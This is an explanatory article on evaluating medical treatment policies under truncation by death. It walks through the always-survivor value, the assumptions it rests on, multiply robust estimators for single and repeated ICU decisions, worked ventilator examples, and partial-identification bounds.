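Hayden, Pauler and Schoenfeld (2005) brought the idea to intensive care, in trials of acute respiratory distress syndrome (sudden, severe lung failure). To get a single estimate instead of a range, they had to make strong assumptions. Zehavi and Nevo explain that Hayden and colleagues assumed that, among patients with the same baseline measurements, survival on one treatment is unrelated to survival or the outcome on the other. Hayden and colleagues also developed a way to check how much the estimate changes when these assumptions fail.

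The argument for scoring policies among always-survivors is that only these patients have an outcome under both treatments, and that they are the same people whichever treatment they get. Rubin contrasts this target with an average that gives deaths a score. In a variation on his invented drug trial, the four strata are equal in size, so the drug saves as many patients as it kills. If every death scores zero, the average effect on quality of life is (200 + 600 − 800 + 0) / 4 = 0, and the drug looks useless even though always-survivors gain 200 points. Rubin objects that the zero mixes facts with value judgments. It could also mislead doctors who later give the drug to healthier people, most of whom would be always-survivors.

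Rubin concludes that the drug is still the better choice, but this also involves a value judgment. He treats the deaths the drug causes and those it prevents as cancelling out, although the patients it saves live with an outcome of 600 and those it kills would have lived with an outcome of 800.

Researchers have also estimated the effect from ordinary medical records, where nobody assigned treatment at random. Mishra-Kalyani, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry*, studied 580 ALS patients at an Emory University clinic, 200 of whom received a feeding tube within a year. After that year, 41.5% of the patients with a tube were alive, compared with 54.2% of the others, but the patients with a tube tended to be sicker from the start. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found that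 the tube raised body mass index, their measure of nutrition, among always-survivors.

### From an effect to the value of a policy

These studies compare treating everyone with treating no one. Chu, Yang and Lu (2023), in *Multiply Robust Off-policy Evaluation and Learning under Truncation by Death*, used the same stratum to score policies that treat only some patients, and believe they were the first to do so. Their reason was that many patients who survive critical illness are left with pain, disability or poor memory.

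For a single decision, let π(x) be the probability that the policy treats a patient with record x. The always-survivor value is

V_AS(π) = E[π(X)Y(1) + (1 − π(X))Y(0) | S(1) = S(0) = 1].

If the policy treats everyone, its value is the always-survivors' mean outcome with treatment. If it treats no one, its value is their mean outcome without treatment. The difference between these two values is the survivor average causal effect.

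To see which policy is best, let τ(x) be the average effect of treatment among always-survivors with record x. The value is then

V_AS(π) = E[Y(0) | always-survivor] + E[π(X)τ(X) | always-survivor].

A policy cannot change the first term. It maximises the second by treating only patients whose records have a positive τ(x). Protected, harmed and never-surviving patients get the same treatment as always-survivors with the same record, but their outcomes do not affect the value.

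### Two assumptions about the strata

Nobody can tell which survivors are always-survivors, so estimating the value requires assumptions beyond the two usual ones in off-policy evaluation. Chu and colleagues assume that, among patients with the same record and treatment, those who drop out of the data would on average have had the same survival and outcomes as those who stay. They also make two assumptions about the strata. *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* points out that methods of this kind rely on additional assumptions to arrive at a single number.

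The first is monotonicity, the assumption that treatment never causes the death of a patient who would otherwise live. In symbols, S(1) ≥ S(0) for every patient. Under this assumption no patients are harmed, so every untreated survivor is an always-survivor.

Statisticians disagree about when monotonicity is plausible. Chu and colleagues think it often is in hospital records, because doctors would not give patients an inferior treatment. Wang and colleagues consider it questionable in trials of acute disease, because running such a trial would usually be unethical if researchers already believed that one treatment saved more lives. The assumption seems safer for some milder interventions. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* adopts it for telecare, where death from the intervention is hard to imagine. Nobody can check monotonicity patient by patient,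 but it implies that treated patients survive at least as often as comparable untreated ones. *Causal Inference with Outcomes Truncated by Death and Missing Not at Random* describes such a comparison in an HIV trial, where the survival rates did not contradict the assumption.

Monotonicity alone still leaves a range of possible effects, and if it is false, that range may not contain the true effect. In Rubin's original example, the true effect among always-survivors is +200. Without further assumptions, the data are consistent with any effect from −200 to +200. Assuming monotonicity narrows the range to between −150 and 0. This range excludes the true effect because monotonicity is false in the example, where 20% of the patients are harmed.

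To reach a single number, Chu and colleagues add principal ignorability, the assumption that always-survivors have the same mean outcome as other survivors on the same treatment, given the measured covariates. Under monotonicity the only other survivors are protected patients who receive treatment, so the assumption becomes

E[Y(1) | always-survivor, X] = E[Y(1) | protected, X].

Suppose two ventilated patients have identical records, but one of them would have died without the ventilator. Under principal ignorability, that patient's expected organ function is no worse than the other's. This is plausible only if the record captures nearly everything that makes some patients both more likely to die and worse off if they live. Good baseline measurements make it more plausible. In the ALS trial on which Rubin advised, for example, earlier readings of lung capacity strongly predicted both survival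 and later lung capacity.

### From observed survivors to always-survivors

With these assumptions, we can calculate the value from the records. Let p(x, a) be the survival rate among patients with record x who received treatment a, and let m(x, a) be the mean outcome of those who survived.

The derivation starts with the principal score, which is the probability, given the record, that a patient is an always-survivor. Under monotonicity, anyone who would survive untreated would also survive with treatment. The principal score is therefore just the chance of surviving untreated. If the record contains everything that influenced both the clinician's choice and survival, this chance equals the survival rate of the untreated patients with that record:

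P(always-survivor | X = x) = P(S(0) = 1 | X = x) = p(x, 0).

We can now average over always-survivors without identifying a single one. A patient with an 80% chance of being an always-survivor counts as 0.8 of a person, and one with a 20% chance counts as 0.2. For any quantity h(X) that depends only on the record,

E[h(X) | always-survivor] = E[p(X, 0)h(X)] / E[p(X, 0)].

The next step is to find the mean outcome of always-survivors with a given record. Without treatment it is m(x, 0), because all untreated survivors are always-survivors. With treatment, the survivors also include protected patients, but principal ignorability means that both groups have the same mean, so it is m(x, 1). If we put these into the formula, we get

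V_AS(π) = E[p(X, 0){π(X)m(X, 1) + (1 − π(X))m(X, 0)}] / E[p(X, 0)].

This is the same as reweighting the observed survivors. The analyst multiplies each treated survivor's inverse probability weight by p(x, 0) / p(x, 1), the share of treated survivors with that record who are always-survivors. If 80% of a group survive with treatment and 60% without it, three-quarters of the treated survivors are always-survivors, so each treated survivor in the group gets three-quarters of the usual weight.

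### The thousand patients again

Suppose we also recorded how ill each of the 1,000 patients in the example was at the start. Assume that half were severely ill and half were less ill, and that within each half, always-survivors and protected patients do equally well on the ventilator.

| Record | Patients | Live if ventilated | Live if not | Mean function if ventilated | Mean function if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
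| Less ill | 500 | 440 | 400 | 70 | 80 |
| Severely ill | 500 | 260 | 100 | 20 | 30 |

These numbers add up to the same strata as before. The principal score is 400/500, or 0.8, for the less ill and 100/500, or 0.2, for the severely ill. The estimated value of ventilating everyone is

(0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 60,

and the value of ventilating no one is

(0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 70.

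Both are correct. The mean of all ventilated survivors is 51.4 because 160 of the 200 protected patients are severely ill, which lowers the mean. The weights remove their influence.

Now suppose the record did not show how ill the patients were. Even if clinicians had ventilated patients at random, the analyst would have to treat them as one group, in which ventilated survivors have a mean of 51.4. Anyone who assumed principal ignorability would take 51.4 as the always-survivors' mean with ventilation, although the true mean is 60. Ventilation would then appear to lower their mean by 18.6 points instead of 10, the same error that comes from comparing survivors directly. The method's accuracy therefore depends on how well the covariates separate always-survivors from protected patients.

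Chu and colleagues offer a correction for this. The analyst chooses a ratio ρ, the protected patients' mean outcome with treatment divided by that of always-survivors with the same record, and multiplies m(x, 1) by

p(x, 1) / (ρp(x, 1) + (1 − ρ)p(x, 0)).

In the example without severity, ρ is 30/60, or 0.5, so the factor is 0.7/0.6 and the estimate rises from 51.4 back to 60. But the analyst cannot estimate ρ from the data and can only try different values. Chu and colleagues tried ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 for their own sepsis patients and the estimated value hardly changed, but the example's ratio of 0.5 is well outside that range.

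The assumption about survival also matters. If we follow Hayden and colleagues and treat survival under the two treatments as independent given the record, the principal score becomes p(x, 1)p(x, 0). The same table, with severity recorded, then gives always-survivors a mean of 63.6 with ventilation and 73.6 without it. The difference is still 10 points, but only because ventilation lowers the mean by the same amount in both halves.

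### The estimator

The formula for the value requires a model of survival and a model of the outcome, and the estimate will be wrong if either model is wrong. Chu and colleagues add a third component, the probability e(x, a) that clinicians choose treatment a for record x, so that errors in one component do not make the estimate wrong. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) had already developed multiply robust estimators for causal effects under principal ignorability. Chu and colleagues construct one for policies that also allows for patients who drop out.

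If we leave dropout aside, we can write their estimator as a ratio of two sums over patients. The denominator adds up

G = p(X, 0) + 1{A = 0} × (S − p(X, 0)) / e(X, 0),

where S is 1 if the patient lived and 0 if not. This is the doubly robust formula from earlier, with survival as the outcome. Its average estimates the share of always-survivors, and is right if either the survival model or the choice model is.

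The numerator adds up

G × {π(X)m(X, 1) + (1 − π(X))m(X, 0)} + R,

where R corrects for the outcome model's misses. It is zero for patients who died. For a treated survivor it is

π(X) × [p(X, 0) / p(X, 1)] × (Y − m(X, 1)) / e(X, 1),

and for an untreated survivor it is

(1 − π(X)) × (Y − m(X, 0)) / e(X, 0).

The estimate is right in large samples if any two of the three components are right, but this is not guaranteed if only one is. If the outcome model is right, its misses average out to zero, and the predictions only need to be weighted correctly. G does this if either the survival model or the choice model is right. If the outcome model is wrong, the other two must both be right so that the corrections have the right weights and cancel the outcome model's error.

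When patients drop out, Chu and colleagues replace e(x, a) with the probability that clinicians choose the treatment and the patient stays in the data. This joint probability still counts as one component because the estimator uses only the product of the treatment probability and the probability of staying.

The design also makes it easier to use flexible machine learning models, which need a lot of data to become accurate. The models' errors affect the final estimate through products of pairs of errors, so two errors of 10%, for example, contribute an error on the order of 1%.

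If monotonicity or principal ignorability is false, the estimate can be wrong even when all three components are exactly right, as with the 51.4 above.

### Simulated patients

Chu and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated data. In each of 500 replications, they generated 1,000 or 2,000 patients with three baseline measurements, a treatment, survival and an outcome, and had 15% or 30% of them drop out. They ran the estimator with all three components correct, with each one wrong in turn, and with flexible models such as random forests. They compared it with outcome regression, inverse probability weighting and the ordinary doubly robust estimator.

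The table shows the results for 2,000 patients, 15% dropout and a policy that mostly follows a fixed rule but sometimes chooses at random. The root-mean-square error measures how far the estimates typically were from the true always-survivor value, and the standard deviation measures how much they varied between replications.

| Estimator | Root-mean-square error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
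| Multiply robust, all components right | 0.111 | 0.110 |
| Multiply robust, choice and dropout models wrong | 0.117 | 0.114 |
| Multiply robust, survival model wrong | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Multiply robust, outcome model wrong | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Multiply robust, flexible models | 0.115 | 0.114 |
| Outcome regression | 0.872 | 0.078 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.660 | 0.141 |
| Doubly robust | 0.514 | 0.090 |

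The standard methods failed because their estimates were biased, not because they were noisy. Outcome regression had the least variable estimates of any method, but they centered on the wrong value. More data helped the standard methods little. When the sample grew from 1,000 to 2,000 patients, the error of the doubly robust estimator fell only from 0.517 to 0.514, while the error of the multiply robust estimator with all components correct fell from 0.159 to 0.111.

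They also used the estimators to search for the best policy among linear rules, which treat a patient when a weighted sum of the measurements is above zero. The best such rule had a true always-survivor value of 3.02. The multiply robust estimates averaged between 3.02 and 3.13, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 93% to 97% of replications. The doubly robust estimates averaged about 2.25, and their intervals almost never contained the true value. The rules learned with the doubly robust method were also worse for always-survivors.

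The comparison is somewhat unfair because the standard methods treat the outcomes of the dead as missing and estimate an average over everyone, not the always-survivor value. Their large errors mainly show that the two values can be far apart.

We also can't tell from the simulations whether the assumptions about the strata are realistic. The simulated outcomes depended on the measurements and the treatment but not on the stratum, so principal ignorability was true by design. Chu and colleagues also used their own identification formula to calculate the true values for the first comparison. The results are good evidence that the estimator works when its assumptions hold and at most one component is wrong.

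### The policy with the highest value

With severity on record, a hospital in the 1,000-patient example can choose among four simple policies.

| Policy | Patients who live | Mean function of survivors | Always-survivor value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilate no one | 500 | 70 | 70 |
| Ventilate only the severely ill | 660 | 56.4 | 68 |
| Ventilate only the less ill | 540 | 62.6 | 62 |
| Ventilate everyone | 700 | 51.4 | 60 |

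The two middle rows are a good argument for the always-survivor value. Ventilating only the severely ill saves 120 more lives than ventilating only the less ill, and 100 always-survivors lose 10 points each, compared with 400 under the other policy. The always-survivor value correctly ranks ventilating only the severely ill higher, but the mean of survivors ranks it lower because most of the patients it saves are in poor condition.

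But the always-survivor value is highest when the hospital ventilates no one, which leaves 200 patients to die whom ventilation would have saved. Ventilating no one would still score highest if ventilation lowered each always-survivor's score by only one point, or if it saved far more lives. If doctors could recognise the 200 protected patients and ventilate only them, the value would be 70, the same as if they let all 200 die. Chu and colleagues recognise that survival has to be considered separately when a policy applies to all patients, and suggest either requiring a minimum survival rate or first sorting patients by their predicted stratum.

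## The always-survivor value for repeated treatment decisions

Doctors reconsider every day whether to ventilate a patient, and Tuesday's choice depends on how the patient did on Monday. Chu and colleagues' method cannot handle these repeated decisions, because Monday's treatment affects both who is alive on Tuesday and what their records contain by then. In a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Park and colleagues extended the always-survivor value to repeated decisions. They worked out the mathematics for two yes-or-no decisions and gave a formula for more than two.

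### Four treatment sequences, sixteen strata

In the two-decision case, doctors see a first record X₁ and choose whether to treat. If the patient survives, the doctors see a second record X₂ and choose again. If the patient also survives the second period, the doctors measure the outcome Y. A policy π now has two rules. The first uses X₁ alone, and the second can also use X₂ and the first treatment.

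Two decisions allow four treatment sequences: no treatment, treatment only at the second decision, treatment only at the first, and treatment at both. A patient would either live or die under each, which gives 2⁴, or 16, principal strata. Park and colleagues label each stratum U with four digits, one for each sequence in that order, where 1 means the patient would be alive at the end. Always-survivors are stratum 1111, and the value of a policy is their mean outcome under it:

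V_AS(π) = E[Y(π) | U = 1111].

Every policy gives each patient one of the four treatment sequences. Always-survivors have an outcome under all four, so their mean outcome is defined for every policy.

Monotonicity now means that adding a treatment at either decision never causes the death of a patient who would otherwise live. Only six of the sixteen strata are consistent with it.

| Stratum | When the patient would live |
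|---|---|
| 0000 | never |
| 0001 | only if treated at both decisions |
| 0011 | whenever treated at the first |
| 0101 | whenever treated at the second |
| 0111 | if treated at least once |
| 1111 | always |

Repeated decisions increase the number of kinds of protected patient from one to four, and some of these patients survive only if they are treated at the right time. A hospital that waits a day and then ventilates everyone saves patients in strata 0101 and 0111 but loses those in 0001 and 0011, whose deaths do not affect the always-survivor value.

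### Survival without treatment as the weight

As with one decision, monotonicity makes the chance of being an always-survivor equal to the chance of surviving untreated, now through both periods. In simplified notation, the formula is

V_AS(π) = E[p₁(X₁) p₂(X₁) Q₁(X₁)] / E[p₁(X₁) p₂(X₁)].

p₁(x₁) is the chance that a patient with first record x₁ survives the first period untreated, and p₂(x₁) is the chance that a patient who does so also survives the second period untreated. To estimate p₂(x₁), the analyst predicts second-period survival from both records, then averages the predictions over the second records of untreated patients who had the same first record and survived the first period. The product p₁p₂, called the principal score, is the patient's weight.

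The last factor, Q₁(x₁), is the mean outcome that the policy would produce for always-survivors whose first record is x₁. Park and colleagues estimate it with backward outcome regression, fitted only to survivors, which they call principal Q-learning. The model for the second decision, Q₂, uses patients who survived both periods and predicts the outcome from both records and both treatments. The model for the first decision uses everyone who survived the first period, and gives Q₁ when the first treatment is set to the one the policy would choose.

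Suppose a policy ventilates none of 1,000 patients in the first period, and in the second ventilates only those who have got worse. In both rows of the table, half of the patients who survive the first period improve and half get worse.

| First record | Patients | Survive first period untreated | Then survive second period untreated | Mean function if improved (not ventilated) | Mean function if worse (ventilated) |
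|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 500 | 90% | 90% | 80 | 70 |
| Severely ill | 500 | 60% | 50% | 50 | 20 |

The weights are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so about 405 of the less ill patients and 150 of the severely ill are always-survivors. Q₁ is the average over improvement and decline, 75 for the less ill and 35 for the severely ill. The policy's value is

(0.81 × 75 + 0.30 × 35) / (0.81 + 0.30) = 64.2.

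Taking the plain average of 50 and 20 for the severely ill requires an assumption that the single-decision version did not need. Park and colleagues assume that, among patients with the same first record and first treatment who survive the first period, the average second record is the same for those who go on to die as for those who survive. So in the example, severely ill patients who improve must be no more likely to survive the second period than those who get worse.

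Suppose instead that 80% of the improved patients would survive it untreated and only 20% of the others. The average is still 50%, so the weight stays at 0.30. But four-fifths of the severely ill always-survivors are patients who improved, so the true mean for severely ill always-survivors is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44, not 35, and the policy's true value is 66.6. The formula would still give 64.2, and recording more patients would not correct the error. The assumption is hard to believe for organ failure, where decline usually signals danger.

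### The weighting form and its corrections

The same value can be calculated without an outcome model. The analyst keeps only patients who survived both periods, stayed in the data, and happened to receive exactly the treatments the policy would have chosen. Each patient's outcome then gets the weight

p₁p₂ / (c₁c₂ × g₁g₂),

and the total is divided by the average of p₁p₂ over all patients, as well as by their number. In each period, c is the probability that clinicians make the policy's choice and the patient stays in the data, while g is the probability of surviving on that treatment.

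Dividing by c₁c₂ is ordinary inverse probability weighting, and the ratio p₁p₂ / g₁g₂ adjusts for protected patients among the survivors, as in the single-decision case.

Park and colleagues combine the two forms in a multiply robust estimator. Its denominator starts from a forecast that the patient would survive untreated and corrects it as news arrives. Let s₀ be the forecast from the first record, and s₁ the forecast after the first period, which is zero if the patient has died. Let s₂ be 1 if the patient survives both periods and 0 if not. Each patient contributes

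G = s₀ + U₁(s₁ − s₀)/c₁ + U₂(s₂ − s₁)/(c₁c₂),

where U₁ is 1 for patients who went untreated in the first period and U₂ is 1 for those who went untreated in both, provided they stayed in the data. The probabilities c₁ and c₂ in this expression are those of going untreated and staying in the data.

For example, an untreated patient might have s₀ = 0.7 and s₁ = 0.8 in a hospital that leaves half of such patients untreated at each decision. If she survives, she contributes 0.7 + 2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.7. If she dies in the second period, she contributes 0.7 + 2 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.8 = −2.3. Neither number can be a probability, but the average over many patients approaches the share of always-survivors.

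The numerator treats outcomes the same way. It starts from G × Q₁, adds one correction when the second record changes the predicted outcome, and adds another when the real outcome is observed. Only survivors whose treatment matched the policy contribute to these corrections. For one decision, the estimator reduces to the one from Chu and colleagues.

### Seven models

The single-decision estimator had three components, of which two had to be right. This one has seven:

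- a choice model for each period, which gives the probability that clinicians choose a treatment and the patient stays in the data
- a survival model for each period, based on everything on record so far
- an early survival forecast, which predicts second-period survival from the first record
- a final outcome model, Q₂
- an early outcome forecast, Q₁

In large samples, the estimate approaches the value given by the formula in any of five cases.

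| Models that may all be wrong | Models that must be right |
|---|---|
| Final outcome model, early outcome forecast | Both choice models, both survival models, early survival forecast |
| Both survival models, early survival forecast | Both choice models, final outcome model, early outcome forecast |
| Second choice model, early outcome forecast | First choice model, both survival models, early survival forecast, final outcome model |
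| Second choice model, first survival model, early survival forecast | First choice model, second survival model, final outcome model, early outcome forecast |
| Both choice models | Both survival models, early survival forecast, final outcome model, early outcome forecast |

So at least four of the seven models must be correct, and it matters which four. If all seven are correct, the estimator is as precise in large samples as the assumptions allow. As in the single-decision case, analysts can use flexible machine learning models.

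To find a good policy, Park and colleagues search among linear rules like those of Chu and colleagues, with one rule for each decision. A small change in a rule's weights either switches some patients' treatment or changes nothing, so the estimated value moves in jumps. They therefore use differential evolution, a search method that keeps a pool of candidate weights and repeatedly combines the better ones. On hospital records, one run of the search took 38 minutes with the multiply robust estimator and under three seconds with the standard doubly robust one.

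According to their theory, halving the typical error in the learned weights may take eight times as many patients, compared with four times as many to halve the error in the estimated value. Imprecise weights lower the value only slightly, though, because it is nearly flat around its maximum.

### How well the estimator recovers the formula

Park and colleagues ran 500 simulations with 2,000 patients and another 500 with 5,000. Each patient had one measurement before each decision. About 84% survived the first period and 65% the second, and a few percent dropped out. The researchers estimated the value of a fixed policy when all seven models were correct, in four scenarios where some models were wrong but the estimator should still work, and in one scenario where it should fail.

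| Models that were wrong | Bias, 2,000 patients | Standard error | Bias, 5,000 patients | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | 0.63 | −0.07 | 0.37 |
| Second survival model, early survival forecast | −0.10 | 0.63 | −0.02 | 0.37 |
| Second choice model, early survival forecast | −0.15 | 1.19 | −0.04 | 1.05 |
| Final outcome model | −0.13 | 1.11 | −0.06 | 0.66 |
| Both outcome models | 0.22 | 1.26 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
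| Both choice models, first survival model | −1.74 | 1.27 | −1.39 | 1.04 |

The results mostly fit the theory. As the sample grows, the bias shrinks toward zero in the first four rows but stays large in the last. The row with both outcome models wrong is less convincing because the bias falls only from 0.22 to 0.18, and chance variation across the 500 runs would explain only about 0.03 of that bias. When all the models were right, the 95% confidence intervals contained the benchmark value in 94.2% of runs with 2,000 patients and 95.2% of runs with 5,000.

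The estimator should work in five cases, including when both choice models are wrong and everything else is right, but none of the scenarios covered that case. Testing it would have been useful because clinicians' reasons for treating a patient are often hard to reconstruct from records.

With 2,000 patients, weighting alone had a standard error of 2.25, compared with 0.63 for the multiply robust estimator, so weighting would need about 13 times as many patients for the same precision. Principal Q-learning had the smallest standard error, 0.48, but it relies on a correct outcome model.

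These results concern the formula, and only indirectly the always-survivors. Park and colleagues calculated the benchmark by putting the true models into their own formula, so the simulations could not reveal when the formula itself gives the wrong answer. There is reason to think it does here, because the second treatment lowers survival in the equations that generated the main simulations. For a patient in the middle of the range who went untreated at first, it cuts the chance of surviving the second period from about 63% to 47%. Some simulated patients would therefore live if untreated and die if treated, which violates monotonicity, yet the formula counts them as always-survivors.

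### How much better the learned policies were

In another 500 runs at each sample size, Park and colleagues searched for the best linear policy with their estimator and with the standard doubly robust one, which treats deaths as dropouts. They then calculated the share of always-survivors for whom each learned policy agreed with the best one.

| Simulation | Patients | Multiply robust | Standard |
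|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 2,000 | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| Main | 5,000 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Second, with fewer deaths | 2,000 | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| Second, with fewer deaths | 5,000 | 98.2% | 97.3% |

With 2,000 patients in the main simulation, the new method gets the treatment right for only five more always-survivors per thousand. This gain is smaller than the typical variation between runs, which was 7 to 8 per thousand. Mistakes fell by more than a third, from 13 per thousand to 8, but there were few to begin with.

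The design of the simulations explains much of this. The outcome depended on the record and the treatment but not on the stratum, so the best treatment for a given record was the same for always-survivors as for everyone else. The best rule was also linear, so neither method had to accept worse results for some patients to get better results for others. The same policy was therefore optimal for both methods, even though they estimate different values.

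The published equations imply that the best policy treats everyone at the first decision and nearly everyone at the second. Treating every patient both times would agree with it for about 98% of always-survivors in the main simulation and about 99% in the second simulation, where neither learned policy agreed with it as often. A harder test would make the best treatment for always-survivors differ from the best treatment for other patients, because that is when the choice of target matters.

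### More decisions, fewer always-survivors

Each additional yes-or-no decision doubles the number of treatment sequences. With K decisions there are 2ᴷ sequences and 2 to the power 2ᴷ strata.

| Decisions | Treatment sequences | Strata | Strata consistent with monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 168 |

With twenty decisions, there are over a million sequences, and the number of strata has more than 300,000 digits. The analyst doesn't need to list the strata, since only one affects the value, but fewer patients belong to that one as the number of decisions grows.

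Without monotonicity, an always-survivor is a patient who would live through every possible sequence of treatments, including dangerous ones. If doctors decide every four hours whether to ventilate, twenty decisions allow about a million sequences, and one of them puts the patient on the ventilator and takes her off again ten times in a row. No doctor would do that, but a patient who would die from it is not an always-survivor, so her outcome doesn't count toward the value of any policy.

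Under monotonicity, anyone who would survive with no treatment would also survive the reckless sequences, so those sequences no longer affect the definition. The always-survivors are then the patients who would survive the whole stay untreated. If 95% of untreated patients survive each period, 90% are still alive after two periods, 60% after ten and 36% after twenty.

The survivors are also sturdier, on average, than the original group. Suppose half the patients have a 99% chance of surviving each untreated period and the other half have a 91% chance, so that the average at the start is again 95%. After twenty periods 48% are still alive, more than in the previous example because the frailest die early. The sturdier half now makes up 84% of the survivors.

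*Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (Barnatchez, Butler and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of drift in pooled ALS trials, where patients were assigned a treatment once, at the start. It compared the always-survivors with all 2,082 patients using standardised mean differences, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Statisticians often treat 0.1 or 0.2 as the point where a gap starts to matter. At six months no gap was above 0.04. At twelve months always-survivors had better lung capacity (0.17), were younger (0.12), and had been declining more slowly before the trial (0.11).

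This gap is modest, but fewer than 10% of the patients were recorded as having died in those twelve months. In the invented example with sturdy and frail patients, the corresponding gap after twenty periods is about 0.7. How far the group drifts in intensive care will depend on how many untreated patients would die and how well their first records predict those deaths.

Drift in the always-survivor group makes it hard to compare one policy's values at different times. The always-survivors at 48 hours include patients who would die on day four under some treatment sequence, and the always-survivors at five days do not. If the policy's value rises between the two times, patients may have recovered, or the sickest may have left the group. Attributing the rise to recovery alone would repeat the mistake of comparing survivors under two treatments, except that the groups differ by time.

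One way around this is to choose a late date, take the patients who would survive until then under every treatment, and follow them from the start. *Survivor average causal effects for continuous time* (2019) defines such cohorts for a single treatment decision, but each cohort is as small as the always-survivor group at the latest date. *Causal Inference for All* (2026) instead includes the whole population by considering each patient's outcomes for as long as that patient would be alive under both treatments. Extending either idea to a million treatment sequences would bring back the problem of reckless sequences.

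### Twenty-five doses

Policies for sepsis often choose among more than two options. The AI Clinician and the policies of Gottesman and colleagues chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. Two decisions allow 625 treatment sequences, and twenty decisions, which cover eighty hours, allow about 9 × 10²⁷. Without assuming monotonicity, an always-survivor would have to survive every sequence, and hardly any patient with severe sepsis could survive both eighty hours of the highest doses of fluid and vasopressor and eighty hours of neither.

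Monotonicity is little help here because it would mean that a higher dose never kills a patient whom a lower dose would save. The highest dose would then always be best for survival, so improving survival would not require learning a dosing policy.

An analyst could reduce the 25 options to treated and untreated. *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death* (2015) describes researchers doing this in trials that compare several doses with a placebo, and warns that the result may not apply to other patients. "Treated" would cover 24 dose combinations, so its effect would depend on how often doctors used each one. A value for "treated" also would not show which dose to give, which is what these policies are meant to decide.

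The analyst could also consider only a few reasonable options at each decision. Removing an option can only enlarge the always-survivor group, because patients then need to survive fewer treatment sequences to qualify. But this makes the group depend on the analyst's list of options. Two research teams with the same hospital records but different lists would score the same policy on different patients, and could get different values even if neither made a mistake.

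### The formula for longer stays

For three or more yes-or-no decisions, Park and colleagues extend the weight to cover every period:

V_AS(π) = E[p₁(X₁) p₂(X₁) ⋯ p_K(X₁) Q₁(X₁)] / E[p₁(X₁) p₂(X₁) ⋯ p_K(X₁)].

Each p_k is the chance of surviving period k untreated after surviving the earlier periods, as predicted from the patient's first record. The analyst again fits the outcome model backwards, now through K steps. The paper also gives a multiply robust estimator for this case, but without a proof.

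They caution that more decisions make the assumptions harder to check and the models harder to fit accurately, and suggest that methods which choose policies by their worst plausible value might help. More decisions also require more models. One decision required three and two required seven, so by the same count twenty would require 79.

The data also become sparse as the number of decisions grows. The weights come from patients who went untreated, and if clinicians leave 80% of patients untreated at each decision, independently of earlier decisions, only about 1% go untreated through all twenty decisions. In practice, these would probably be the patients who least needed treatment.

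A long stay also limits who could benefit from the policy. Park and colleagues suggest, as one option, using it only for patients whose predicted chance of being an always-survivor is above a cutoff such as 95%. To qualify, a patient needs about a 97.5% chance of surviving each period untreated if there are two decisions, and about 99.7% if there are twenty. Patients who are that likely to survive without treatment have little need for an intensive care policy.

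## The view that the always-survivor value needs bounds and a survival floor

Even for a single treatment decision, the always-survivor value has two serious weaknesses. A policy that lets protected patients die can score highest, and analysts can calculate the value only if they assume principal ignorability, which means that protected patients do as well on treatment as similar always-survivors. Zi Huang and Zhichao Jiang address both weaknesses in *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* (October 2026). They still judge outcomes only among always-survivors, but they report a range for the value instead of a single number, along with a measure of survival. Jiang earlier helped develop the multiply robust estimators that rely on principal ignorability. He and Huang now think such assumptions are often hard to justify, though they still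 assume monotonicity.

### A survival rate beside the value

A policy can do well by always-survivors and still cause deaths in the other strata, so Huang and Jiang also calculate how many protected and harmed patients would live under it. Monotonicity rules out harmed patients, which leaves one number, the protected survival rate:

B(π) = E[{p(X, 1) − p(X, 0)}π(X)] / E[p(X, 1) − p(X, 0)].

p(x, 1) and p(x, 0) are the survival rates of treated and untreated patients with record x. The difference p(x, 1) − p(x, 0) is the share of patients with that record who are protected, meaning they live only if the policy treats them. The formula uses only survival outcomes, so it does not depend on principal ignorability.

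In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 160 of the 200 protected patients are severely ill and 40 are less ill. The four policies then compare as follows.

| Policy | Always-survivor value | Protected survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilate no one | 70 | 0% |
| Ventilate only the severely ill | 68 | 80% |
| Ventilate only the less ill | 62 | 20% |
| Ventilate everyone | 60 | 100% |

The second column shows that accepting a 2-point loss for the average always-survivor would save 80% of the protected patients.

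### How far records can narrow the value

Huang and Jiang work with binary outcomes, such as whether a patient does well or badly. Hospital records show how many always-survivors do well without treatment, but not how many do well with it, because treated survivors also include protected patients.

Suppose that 70% of patients with a certain record survive with treatment and 50% without it, and that 60% of the treated survivors do well. Out of 100 treated patients, 70 live, of whom 50 are always-survivors and 20 are protected patients. Of the 70, 42 do well, but the records do not show how those 42 divide between the two groups. If all 20 protected patients do well, only 22 of the 50 always-survivors do, which is 0.44. If none of the protected patients do well, 42 of the 50 always-survivors do, which is 0.84, and the true share could be anywhere between these two values.

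For the general formula, let a(x) be the share of always-survivors with record x who would do well if treated, and b(x) the same share for protected patients. The share among all treated survivors, m(x, 1), is a weighted average of the two:

m(x, 1) = [p(x, 0) / p(x, 1)] a(x) + [1 − p(x, 0) / p(x, 1)] b(x).

Nobody knows b(x), but it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 and then to 0, and solving for a(x), gives

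max{[p(x, 1)m(x, 1) − p(x, 1) + p(x, 0)] / p(x, 0), 0} ≤ a(x) ≤ min{p(x, 1)m(x, 1) / p(x, 0), 1}.

The maximum and minimum keep the bounds between 0 and 1. The bounds are sharp, which means every value between them is consistent with the same records. Only a further assumption or a new kind of data could narrow them.

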